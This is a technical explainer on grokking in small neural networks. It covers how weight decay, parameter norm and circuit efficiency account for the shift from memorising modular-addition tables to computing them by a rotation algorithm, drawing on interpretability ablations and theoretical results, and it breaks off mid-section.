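# Weight decay, parameter norm and the removal of memorisation in grokking

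## What is grokking, and what does weight decay do to a network?

Grokking is a delayed kind of learning seen in some small neural networks. A network first gets all its training examples right while doing no better than chance on examples it has not seen. Much later, with training unchanged, it begins to get the unseen examples right too, often nearly all of them.

The delay is odd because of how training works. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its weights. An optimiser measures the network's error on the training examples (the loss), finds the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest (the gradient), and takes a small step in the opposite direction. The learning rate, written η, sets the size of the step. Once the loss is close to zero, little seems left to correct, and most practitioners would expect the network to stay roughly as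 it is. In grokking, the most important change comes after that point. One leading explanation is based on weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step.

### The discovery and the standard experiment

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported and named the effect in *Grokking*. They used small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) and tables of the form a ∘ b = c, where ∘ might be addition, division or the composition of permutations. They trained each network on part of a table and tested it on the rest. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't indicate that 12 comes after 11.

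In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, on division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 optimisation steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to reach the same level. They ran this experiment without weight decay to show how late generalisation can begin, so an explanation based on weight decay does not easily account for the most famous example of grokking. Most of their other runs did use weight decay. When they compared training methods on the table of permutations of five objects, adding weight decay more than halved the data the network needed to generalise, relative to most of the alternatives. They also found that networks took longer to generalise when trained on less data. With around 25–30% of that table in training, removing a further 1% raised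 the median time to generalise by 40–50%.

Later work settled on addition modulo a prime number p as the task to study. It works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after eight o'clock is one o'clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 60 and 70 is 17. With p = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, few enough to test a network on all of them. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023) call modular addition the fruit fly of grokking in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, an illustrated introduction to the subject.

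In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) ran a version of the experiment that many others have copied. They trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of the pairs, about 3,800 sums, and kept the other 8,900 or so for testing. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set. Each update used the whole set, so an epoch here is also a single step. Training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbed to nearly 100%.

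Held-out sums are a clean test of what the network has learned. Memorised training answers don't help with a pair that wasn't in the training set, and a blind guess is right once in 113 times. A network that answers almost all the held-out pairs correctly must be computing something close to addition, and Nanda and colleagues found that theirs did so by a trigonometric method. The delay depends on the amount of training data. When they trained on enough of the table, training and test loss dropped together.

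### Why the loss keeps falling after every answer is right

For each input the network produces one score per possible answer, 113 of them in this task. These scores are the logits. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit, and a function called softmax turns the whole set into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the correct answer receives, averaged over the training examples. For one example with logits s₁ to s₁₁₃, where s is the logit of the correct answer,

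loss = −log [ exp(s) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s₁₁₃)) ].

Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, whereas cross-entropy also depends on how much it exceeds the others. Suppose the correct logit exceeds each of the 112 others by the same gap g. The loss is then log(1 + 112·exp(−g)). At a gap of 5, accuracy is already 100%, but the correct answer's probability is only 0.57 and the loss is 0.56. Doubling all the logits raises the gap to 10 and lowers the loss to 0.005, and doubling them again lowers the loss to about 0.0000002, without changing the accuracy.

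Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that if a classifier gets every training example right, multiplying all its logits by any constant greater than 1 lowers the cross-entropy. The loss on an example is log(1 + the sum of exp(wrong logit − correct logit)), and every difference is negative when the answer is right. Multiplying by the constant makes each difference more negative, so every term in the sum shrinks. As the constant grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches it.

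A network can produce larger logits most easily by having larger weights. Consider a network of L layers with no bias terms (constants added at each layer) and with ReLU units, which pass positive values through and set negative ones to zero. Multiplying every weight by c multiplies every logit by c to the power L, so with three layers, weights 10% larger give logits 33% larger. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) reports that once a network trained without weight decay has fitted its examples, further training largely scales up its logits. The updates turned towards the direction that does this, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.9 in the output layers (1 would be a perfect match). The paper notes that squared-error loss behaves differently because a logit that overshoots its target can increase the loss.

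### The parameter norm and the two forms of weight decay

The parameter norm measures the overall size of a network's weights. If θ is the list of all the weights, the norm ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, so a network with two weights, 3 and 4, has a norm of 5. One weight of 10 gives the same norm as a hundred weights of 1, so a small norm does not by itself mean that few of the weights are nonzero.

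Weight decay pulls the norm down, and it comes in two forms. In the first, the researcher adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖², to the loss, with λ setting its strength. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so a plain gradient step takes ηλθ off the weights in addition to whatever change the training examples call for. In the second form the loss stays as it was and the optimiser shrinks the weights in a separate operation:

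θ ← θ − ηλθ.

Nanda and colleagues used the second form with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, which removes a thousandth of every weight at every step. A weight that the training examples did nothing to maintain would halve in about 700 steps and shrink to less than a ten-thousandth of its original size after 10,000.

For plain gradient descent, the two forms are equivalent if λ is adjusted for the learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved that no choice of penalty strength makes them equivalent under adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step for each weight separately. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If the penalty is part of the loss, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same estimate. Suppose two weights both equal 1, but one has gradients of typical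 size 0.01 and the other has gradients of typical size 1. A small penalty then pulls the first weight towards zero about a hundred times more strongly than the second, although the weights are equally large.

Their remedy was AdamW, which applies Adam's scaling to the training gradient alone and then shrinks all weights by the same fraction. In the notation of Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, the full update is

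θ ← θ − η( m̂/(√v̂ + ε) + λθ ),

where m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ is a running average of its square, and ε is a tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that prevents division by zero. AdamW is now standard well beyond toy tasks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives λ = 0.1 as the typical value for training large language models.

The distinction matters for reading the grokking literature because theory and experiment do not always use the same form. Varma and colleagues, for example, use the penalty in their theory, which gives them a single quantity to minimise, but run their experiments with AdamW. The penalty is a fair but approximate guide to what AdamW does. Barron and colleagues show that the two become more similar again late in training, when the gradients have fallen far below ε and AdamW acts like a penalty of strength ελ.

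After memorisation, two forces act on the weights. Cross-entropy makes them larger, but its effect weakens as the network's confidence grows, while weight decay shrinks them in proportion to their size. Barron and colleagues saw these forces balance on addition modulo 31, using a close relative of Adam and a version of cross-entropy that they had corrected for rounding errors. They tracked the margin, which is the lead of the correct logit over all the others combined. The margin kept rising without weight decay, but with weight decay it levelled off at the value they had calculated, log(1/ε), or about 18.4 for the usual ε.

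The outcome of training depends heavily on the amount of weight decay. Pearce and colleagues trained over a thousand networks on a simpler task, reporting whether the first three digits of a string of thirty 1s and 0s contained an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks only memorised the training data. A moderate amount produced grokking, and a larger amount made training and test loss fall together. With too much, the networks learned nothing. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that only a limited range of weight decay worked for arithmetic modulo 97, and ranked weight decay above depth and architecture as the factor that controls grokking.

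### The argument in three premises

A circuit is a mechanism inside a network that carries out some part of its work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, traces the term to a programme that Chris Olah and colleagues set out in 2020, which treated networks as interpretable features joined by understandable algorithms. Varma and colleagues use the word more loosely, for any internal mechanism that maps inputs to logits. Two such circuits can operate in one network at once, each contributing to the final logits, and they can share neurons. A memorising circuit gives the right answers only on the training examples, while a generalising circuit computes the rule and so is also right on unseen examples.

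The argument, as Varma and colleagues set it out, has three premises:

1. A memorising circuit and a generalising circuit can each fit the training data.
2. The generalising circuit reaches the same training loss with a smaller parameter norm.
3. Training builds the generalising circuit more slowly.

A network trained with weight decay will therefore memorise first and generalise later. The memorising circuit forms early and takes training accuracy to 100%, which makes the cross-entropy low but leaves the parameter norm large. As the generalising circuit forms, it can produce the same logits with a smaller norm. Relying more on this circuit lowers the sum of cross-entropy and weight penalty, so training continues to strengthen it, while the memorising circuit, which now contributes little that the generalising one does not, decays. Test accuracy rises when the memorising circuit's wrong outputs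 on unseen examples no longer outweigh the generalising circuit's correct ones.

The network shifts from memorising to generalising because the generalising circuit needs less norm, and the shift is delayed because that circuit is learned more slowly. Varma and colleagues tested this explanation in a small simulation, using two ready-made lookup tables in place of learned circuits. When the generalising table needed more norm than the memorising one, test loss never fell. When both tables grew at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss and there was no grokking. The simulation shows that the three premises together are enough to produce the delay, but not whether real networks satisfy them.

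*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) still uses this account but states it without referring to circuits: once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay removes weight along the directions in which small changes don't affect the training outputs.

The three premises are not specific to addition or to small networks. Developers also pretrain large language models with cross-entropy over logits, one for each possible next piece of text, and commonly use AdamW with some weight decay. If the argument applies there, pretraining should also gradually remove stored answers and leave compact, general algorithms in their place. Varma and colleagues expect the ideas of circuit, efficiency and speed of learning to apply to realistic models, but they note that language modelling draws on many families of circuits, including those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, which vary widely in efficiency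 and speed of learning. Pearce and colleagues raise the possibility that the largest models are grokking many things at different speeds. The question is whether the weight-decay argument is right about the small networks it was made for, and whether it gives any reason to expect a pressure towards compact general algorithms in the pretraining of large ones.

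## What was seen inside a network as it grokked?

The weight-decay argument assumes that a network contains both a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, and that the first fades as the second takes over. To check this, researchers must be able to recognise each circuit. Nanda and colleagues made this possible for modular addition by working out which algorithm their transformer had learned. They could then examine the network at earlier points in training and follow the algorithm as it formed.

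### Addition by rotation

The algorithm treats numbers as angles. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, each step from one number to the next is 1/113 of a turn, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. An angle that goes past a full turn comes back to where it started, so 130 lands on the same point as 17, just as it does in addition modulo 113.

The step between neighbouring numbers can also be larger. At frequency k it is k/113 of a turn, so the number a sits at the angle w·a, where w = 2πk/113 and 2π is a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which they call its key frequencies. The network does three things for each key frequency.

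1. The embedding, the part of the network that turns each input number into a list of values, supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these values and combine the products into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), following the addition formulas from school trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
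3. The output weights compute cos(w(a+b−c)) for every possible answer c. This is cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which needs no further multiplication of inputs because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers stored in the weights.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero, so the score is highest when c equals a + b or differs from it by a multiple of 113.

A clock with seven hours is small enough to work by hand. Take 5 + 4 at frequency 1, where each hour is 51.4 degrees. The cosine and sine for 5 are −0.22 and −0.97, and those for 4 are −0.90 and −0.43. The addition formulas give

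cos: (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22

sin: (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) = 0.97.

These are the cosine and sine for 2, which is 9 modulo 7. In the last step, the answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6 score −0.90.

With 113 numbers, a single frequency scores the right answer only slightly higher than some wrong ones. For 60 + 70, frequency 14 gives the correct answer, 17, a score of 1, but it gives 25 a score of 0.998, because 25 is eight steps from 17 and eight steps of 14/113 of a turn make almost one full turn. Frequency 35 gives 25 a score of −0.990. If all five key frequencies counted equally, 17 would score 5 and 25 about 1.4. The real network weights the five cosines somewhat differently, but they still all peak at the right answer and mostly cancel elsewhere.

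### How the algorithm was confirmed

Some of the evidence that the network works this way comes from matching formulas to its weights and activity. Nanda and colleagues used the Fourier transform, which rewrites any list of numbers as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Only six frequencies were noticeably present in the embedding, and the later layers used five of them. Of the 512 neurons in the middle of the network, 433 responded to the inputs in a pattern largely explained by a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency the later layers used, accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits.

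A formula can fit a network's output well even if the network doesn't depend on it, so Nanda and colleagues deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss again, a procedure called ablation. The intact network had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷. Deleting any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, while deleting any other frequency did no harm. When they deleted everything except the key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. When they blocked the ten directions in neuron activity that carry the cosines and sines of the sum to the output, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers equal probability.

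Four more networks that started from different random weights passed the same test. They used other frequencies, usually four of them, so the particular set depends on the starting weights. Deleting the key frequencies raised their losses to between 6.5 and 11, and deleting everything else cut the losses to roughly a quarter of their original values. These ablations are causal evidence that, in the finished networks, the rotation algorithm produces the right answers and the rest is, on balance, slightly harmful noise. They don't show how the algorithm formed or why the memorised answers disappeared.

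### Two losses that separate the circuits

For the history of training, Nanda and colleagues turned their ablations into two measurements that they could repeat at any point in a run.

*Restricted loss* is the loss when only the generalising circuit contributes. It is computed from the logits for all pairs of inputs, after setting everything to zero except the constant term and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. If the network contains a working adder, restricted loss is low even when the network's actual answers are still wrong.

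To measure *excluded loss*, they instead remove the five key frequencies and compute the loss on the training examples alone. Memorised answers should be spread over all the frequencies, because nothing ties them to those five, so the removal should affect them little. Excluded loss is therefore low while the network gets its training answers from memory, and it rises as those answers come to depend on the adder.

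Both measurements use the frequencies of the final network, so researchers can only calculate them after a run has finished and cannot use them to predict when a network will grok. Excluded loss also rests on the assumption that memorisation is spread out over the frequencies.

### Three phases

With these two curves, Nanda and colleagues divided their main run into three phases.

Memorisation lasted from the start of training to about epoch 1,400. Training loss and excluded loss fell together, while restricted loss and test loss stayed high, because the network was fitting its training examples without using the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the weights grow during this phase until weight decay limits their growth.

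Nanda and colleagues call the phase from epoch 1,400 to 9,400 circuit formation. Training loss and test loss both stayed flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the training answers were coming less from memory and more from the adder. The sum of squared weights, which is the square of the parameter norm, fell smoothly throughout.

Cleanup ran from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The sum of squared weights dropped sharply, restricted loss kept falling, and excluded loss levelled off. The embedding and the output weights became concentrated on a few frequencies much faster than before. Test loss fell suddenly only in this phase, so the jump known as grokking came thousands of epochs after the network had begun to build the general algorithm.

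The adder could be present for so long without improving test accuracy because the network adds the two circuits' logits together. Suppose that, partway through training, the generalising circuit puts the right answer 5 points ahead of every other answer, and the memorising circuit puts one answer 10 points ahead. On a training pair both circuits favour the right answer, which leads by 15. On an unseen pair the memorising circuit favours an arbitrary answer, usually a wrong one, which ends up 5 points ahead of the right one, so the network fails on nearly every test pair. Once the memorising circuit's lead falls below 5, the right answer has the highest logit. Because that lead is similar for many pairs, a gradual decline can correct most of them within a short time.

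When Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies in the logits of a partly trained network, its accuracy improved. Leftover memorisation had been interfering with an algorithm that already worked.

The evidence that weight decay is the driving force is weaker. The norm falls when the adder forms and falls faster during cleanup, but this timing could reflect a shared cause or a coincidence. Nanda and colleagues say only that circuit formation "likely" happens because of weight decay. In their one intervention, they trained a network without weight decay, and it did not grok and its excluded loss never rose. This suggests that weight decay is a cause in their setup, but does not establish that it works by lowering the total norm.

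All five of their networks finished memorising by around epoch 1,400, but circuit formation and cleanup happened at different times in each.

### The same phases in other groups

Addition modulo 113 might be a special case, since few problems fit a circle so neatly. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on seven groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two members. Their main example was the group of 120 rearrangements of five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

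The networks used a broader version of the rotation algorithm. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each member so that multiplying two members' matrices gives the matrix of their combination. A group has several basic representations. The network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each candidate answer c by multiplying the product by the inverse of c's matrix and adding up the diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. Rotations of a circle are 2 × 2 matrices, so the adder of Nanda and colleagues is an instance of this algorithm in which each frequency is a representation.

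In the main example, the network relied on two representations, one made of 4 × 4 matrices and the other of the single numbers +1 and −1. Chughtai and colleagues confirmed this by ablation. Deleting the product of the 4 × 4 matrices from the neurons raised the loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, and deleting the product of the single numbers raised it to 0.0009. When they replaced the neurons' activity with the exact matrix entries, the loss fell by 70%. They also tracked restricted and excluded loss during training and again found memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup, though the phases partly overlapped.

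The group has two representations made of 4 × 4 matrices. Across their 50 runs, networks more often learned the one that performs worse for the same weight norm, so efficiency alone doesn't decide which generalising circuit a network learns. This doesn't contradict the premise that generalising circuits are more efficient than memorising ones, because both of these circuits generalise.

### Which part of the network goes away?

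"Cleanup" suggests that the network removes something, but this is hard to see when all the training labels are correct, because memorisation and the rule give the same answer on every training example. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) separated the two by giving some training examples wrong labels, which a network can reproduce only by memorising them.

Doshi and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, a design for which researchers know an exact solution to modular addition. In that solution each neuron's weights form a wave of a single frequency, so they could score every neuron by how close its weights came to such a wave. To compute the score, called the inverse participation ratio, they took the sizes of the neuron's Fourier components and divided the sum of their fourth powers by the square of the sum of their squares.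 The score is 1 for a neuron with all its weight on one component and 1/50 for a neuron with its weight spread equally over 50.

Without weight decay, and with 35% of the training labels wrong, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on both the corrupted training set and the clean test set. Its neurons fell into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group. To see what each group did, Doshi and colleagues removed neurons in order of score. When they started with the lowest-scoring neurons, accuracy on the wrong labels fell, while accuracy on test examples and correctly labelled training examples stayed high. Starting with the highest-scoring neurons had the reverse effect. This is causal evidence that this network used largely different neurons to memorise labels and to compute the rule.

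With enough weight decay, the network generalised perfectly and gave the true sums even on the mislabelled training examples, so its training accuracy ended near 65%. It had first reached high accuracy on both the training and test sets while memorising the wrong labels. Weight decay then caused it to unlearn those labels, even though this abruptly lowered its training accuracy.

Doshi and colleagues describe weight decay as converting memorising neurons into generalising ones. They compared finished networks and found that those trained with more weight decay have more high-scoring neurons and almost no low-scoring ones. This is consistent with conversion, but the comparison doesn't track individual neurons from one role to the other. They also found that a network can suppress memorisation without removing it. When they used batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each neuron's output,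 the low-scoring neurons remained, but the layer reduced their contribution and increased that of the others.

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, found that a network's predictions came to depend on only a few neurons as it grokked. The task was sparse parity, in which the network is given a string of 40 values, each +1 or −1, and must report the product of three of them without being told which three. They trained a network with 1,000 hidden neurons on 1,000 examples, using weight decay. Around the time test accuracy jumped, the number of neurons needed to reproduce the network's predictions fell by orders of magnitude, to between six and eight. The weights of these neurons had begun to grow rapidly shortly before the jump, while the weights of most of the others shrank towards zero. The total norm can therefore fall while part of the network is growing.

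Pruning supports half of this account, since a handful of neurons was enough to reproduce the finished network's answers. The other half is that the growth of those neurons caused the jump. The evidence for this is that the curves line up in time, and Merrill and colleagues say only that a causal link is likely. The pattern they found may also depend partly on the task. Six or eight neurons are enough to compute the product of three values, whereas the solution to modular addition uses many neurons whose errors cancel.

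Merrill and colleagues add that the early circuit is "not exactly memorizing". When they trained a transformer on modular addition, its test accuracy before grokking was above chance and matched the share of test pairs whose swapped version was in the training set. The network seemed to have already learned that a + b equals b + a. On division, where swapping the numbers changes the answer, accuracy before grokking was close to zero.

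### Memorisation and rule in the same neurons

Newer experiments suggest that the split into two groups of neurons depends on the kind of network. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, repeated the wrong-label experiment on ReLU networks, which are much closer to those in common use. Sorting neurons into memorising and generalising ones improved test accuracy only to a limited extent. Keeping the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights and deleting the rest worked far better. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network got nearly all test sums right. A network made from the deleted frequencies still reproduced many of the wrong labels and did poorly on the test.

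Cleanup in such a network would have to happen inside neurons, which is how He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained a ReLU network on three quarters of the addition table modulo 23, with clean labels and strong weight decay. During memorisation all the frequencies in a neuron grew, at different speeds. The leading frequency then kept growing while weight decay pruned the others, and test loss fell sharply. Weight decay became the dominant force only from about step 10,000, when most of the improvement was over. The total norm was still rising during the pruning, whereas in the main run of Nanda and colleagues it was already falling while the circuit formed. Evidently, weight decay can prune the other frequencies without the total norm falling. He and colleagues' account is an interpretation of curves, although they support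 the competition between frequencies with a proof for a simplified network.

The general algorithm may also be present earlier than the three phases imply. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes ReLU networks trained on modular addition with wrong labels. The researchers read each neuron's frequency and the alignment of its waves from weights taken during the memorisation phase, then used these values to build an idealised network. It was highly accurate, even when the real network never generalised. This suggests that grokking sharpens a structure that already exists by the time the network has fitted the training examples. However, the idealised network was built with perfect waves, so its accuracy shows that the original weights contain the right frequencies and alignments, not that the real network could already use them.

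Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, reached a related conclusion about the last phase. Their method divides a network's predictions into contributions from each weight, training example and training step, and a separate contribution from weight decay. They applied it to a transformer that learned addition modulo 113, fitted its training set by about step 800 and reached 100% test accuracy at step 1,939. The output layer had the most influence during memorisation. The attention layer and the first layer of neurons then built a usable representation of the sum. In the final phase, weight decay gained influence relative to the training examples, mainly on the embedding and the output layer, and these outer layers became aligned with the middle ones. On this view, cleanup includes adjusting the outer layers to match the middle layers, which already work, as well as removing memorised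 answers.

The influence scores alone could not establish this, as Eichin and colleagues note that their framework is not designed to give causal explanations. They therefore moved layers between networks. A new network with middle layers copied from the finished one and random weights elsewhere generalised within 200 steps and skipped memorisation. Middle layers copied from step 1,539, before training was complete, worked almost as well. Putting the finished embedding and output layer into half-trained networks improved their predictions, whereas other combinations of finished layers made the predictions worse. The middle layers of the half-trained networks were already good enough for addition, and the outer layers were limiting performance.

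## Why would the general solution need smaller weights?

The second premise of the weight-decay argument is that the general algorithm needs less parameter norm than the memorised answers. If it needed more, weight decay would protect memorisation. The experiments in the last section showed a general algorithm forming inside networks while memorised answers faded, but they did not establish this premise. Varma and colleagues proposed a reason why the algorithm should need less norm and tested predictions drawn from it.

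### Circuit efficiency

One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with a smaller parameter norm. The logits must be equal because any circuit has a small norm when its logits are tiny.

To compare the efficiency of circuits, Varma and colleagues scale them all to the same average logit and then compare their norms. They write P for a circuit's norm at this scale, and a lower P means a more efficient circuit. Dividing logit by norm would not work, because the ratio can change when the weights are scaled. Suppose a circuit in a three-layer network has a norm of 10 and gives the right answer a logit of 5. Doubling every weight raises the norm to 20 and the logit to 40, so the ratio rises from 0.5 to 2, although the computation is the same.

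Earlier work on generalisation had the same problem. In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) noted that minimising cross-entropy keeps enlarging the weights, so the final norm mostly reflects how long training lasted. To correct for this, they divided their norms by the margin, which is the correct logit minus the largest of the other logits.

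### How weight decay divides the work

Varma and colleagues analyse a simple model with two ready-made circuits, one that generalises and one that memorises. Training can adjust their strengths, w_G and w_M. Both circuits give the correct answer on training examples, so that answer's logit is w_G + w_M.

The next step is to work out what a given strength costs. In a simple ReLU network of κ layers, logits grow as the κth power of the weights, so making a circuit's logits w times larger takes weights that are w^(1/κ) times larger. The circuit's squared norm then becomes w^(2/κ)·P². The squared norm of the whole network is

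w_G^(2/κ)·P_G² + w_M^(2/κ)·P_M².

Cross-entropy on the training examples depends only on the sum w_G + w_M. Weight decay determines how that sum is split between the two circuits, because some splits have a smaller squared norm than others.

Suppose P_G = 1 and P_M = 2, so that the memorising circuit needs twice the norm for the same logit, and the total logit is 10. With κ = 1 the penalty is w_G² + 4w_M², where w_G and w_M are the logits that the general and memorising circuits contribute. The penalty is 100 with the general circuit alone and 400 with memorisation alone. It is lowest when the general circuit contributes 8 and memorisation contributes 2, which gives 64 + 16 = 80. Some memorisation survives because each extra unit of logit from a circuit adds more to the penalty than the one before. Raising the general circuit from 9 to 10 adds 19, while the first unit of memorisation adds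 only 4.

With κ = 2 the penalty is w_G + 4w_M. Each unit of logit now adds 1 to the penalty if it comes from the general circuit and 4 if it comes from the memorising one, however strong either circuit already is, so the solution with the smallest penalty has no memorisation.

| κ | Cheapest split (general, memorised) | Cost of cheapest split | Cost if all general | Cost if all memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
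| 1 | 8, 2 | 80 | 100 | 400 |
| 1.5 | 9.85, 0.15 | 21.4 | 21.5 | 86.2 |
| 2 | 10, 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| 3 | 10, 0 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 18.6 |

For κ below 2, the cheapest split is the one at which a little more logit would cost the same from either circuit. Setting the two derivatives equal gives

w_G / w_M = (P_M / P_G)^(2κ/(2−κ)).

With κ = 1, the exponent is 2 and the ratio is 4, as in the example. Varma and colleagues reproduced grokking in a simulation with the same two norms and κ = 1.2, which makes the general circuit eight times as strong as the memorising one. They also prove a version of this result for any number of circuits that give identical logits on the training data. Every circuit keeps some strength when κ is below 2, but the less efficient circuits have none when κ is 2 or more.

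Their theorem describes only the lowest point of the loss, and training may not reach it. Above κ = 2, pure memorisation is also a local minimum, so any small change from it raises the loss. With κ = 3, a network that only memorises has a loss of 18.57. Moving 0.1 of the logit to the general circuit reduces memorisation's share of the loss by 0.12 but increases the general circuit's share by 0.22, because at this depth a circuit adds the most loss per unit of logit when it is weakest. The total loss rises until the general circuit supplies about 0.15 of the logit, and does not fall below its starting value until that circuit supplies a little over 0.5. The barrier is low, and a real network may begin on the far side of it, since it starts from random weights rather than from pure memorisation. Still, the general circuit's greater efficiency does not guarantee that a deep network will end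 up using it.

The model is greatly simplified. The squared norms add up in this way only if the two circuits use different weights, but Liu and Lu found the rule and the memorised labels in the same neurons. The model also assumes that training can only strengthen or weaken finished circuits, whereas real training can also improve them.

### The cost of one more example

The model takes P_G and P_M as given. Varma and colleagues explain why P_M should be larger by considering what happens when the training set grows by one example.

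Suppose one example is added to the training set. If a network trained on the smaller set already gets the new example right, its weights can stay as they are. Otherwise the weights have to change, and their norm will usually increase. The norm cannot fall on average, because a network with a smaller norm that fitted the larger set would also fit the smaller one, and training on the smaller set should have found it.

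A circuit that computes a + b gives the correct answer to every new sum, so P_G should not depend on the size of the training set. A memorising circuit has to store nearly every new answer, so P_M should keep rising as the training set grows. With four or five examples, a lookup table presumably needs smaller weights than a set of rotations. P_M overtakes P_G at some larger size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size. Weight decay should produce grokking well above this size, but well below it weight decay should favour memorisation and the network should never grok.

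In the two-circuit model, test accuracy changes abruptly at this point because the network gets an unseen pair right only if w_G exceeds w_M. For any κ below 2, the split with the lowest weight-decay penalty has w_G equal to w_M when P_G equals P_M. A slight change in dataset size then determines whether nearly all test answers are right or wrong.

The argument does not guarantee that the general solution will ever need smaller weights than memorisation on a particular task. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that a table may be so small that memorising all of it still takes smaller weights than learning the rule. Whether the rule for addition needs small enough weights has to be calculated or measured.

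### What mathematicians can prove about addition

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied simplified networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on the complete addition table. They calculated which weights give the largest margin for a fixed norm, which is equivalent to finding the smallest norm for a fixed margin. If the hidden layer has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, every solution with the largest margin is made of waves. Each neuron uses a single frequency, and every frequency appears in at least one neuron. They also constructed a solution without this structure that fits the whole table but has a smaller margin.

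The theorem supports the claim that rotations can perform addition with small weights, but with qualifications. It uses the cube root of the sum of the neurons' cubed norms instead of the usual parameter norm. It also predicts that a network will use all the frequencies, whereas the transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five. And it covers only a network that has seen the complete table, so it cannot provide a comparison between the rule and memorising part of the table.

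*Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) does give a proof for partial tables. It considers a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on a fixed share of the table chosen at random. Many different settings of the weights can tie for the smallest norm at which the network fits these examples with a given margin. The paper proves that, as the modulus p grows, even the worst of these settings gets almost all the unseen sums right.

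Their proof bounds the squared norm of both kinds of solution. They first construct a rotation circuit that needs only about log p frequencies and, in every sum, scores the right answer between 1 and 9 higher than each wrong one. Its squared norm grows no faster than p^(2/3), apart from a factor involving log p. They then show that a network which fits the examples but gets a fixed share of the other sums wrong must have a larger norm. Because such a network could be tailored to the particular examples it was given, they list all the patterns of error that small-norm networks can have before the examples are drawn. The list is short enough that a random sample of the table almost certainly includes an error from every pattern on it. It follows that the squared norm of a network that fits the examples but fails elsewhere grows at least about as fast as p^(5/6), again apart from factors of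 log p.

The gap between p^(2/3) and p^(5/6) grows slowly with p, and the proof leaves the constants unspecified, so it implies little about p = 113. It also applies to the smallest-norm solutions, not the ones that training finds. Gu and colleagues report that, in practice, the share of the table needed for addition fell from 33% at p = 47 to 20% at p = 211. The number of examples needed still rose, from roughly 730 to 8,900.

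A network can represent the rule with small weights because the table has structure, even if that structure isn't visible. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the rows, columns and symbols of addition modulo 97, the result looked like noise, and a polynomial describing it had 9,118 terms. All 30 networks trained on ten such tables memorised and then generalised. Gu and colleagues also built random tables in which each symbol appears once in every row and column, as in addition. The 24 networks trained on those tables fitted their examples but got less than 0.14% of the unseen entries right, which is below chance. Such a table has no rule to find, and a counting argument shows that for almost all tables of this kind, no learning method could succeed.

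### Measuring the two costs

Varma and colleagues' first prediction was that the parameter norm needed for a given logit rises with dataset size for memorisation and stays constant for the rule. To test this, they needed networks containing only one of the two circuits. They trained networks on random labels to get ones that only memorised. To get networks that used only the rule, they trained on large parts of the addition table modulo 113 and checked that the rotation algorithm accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits.

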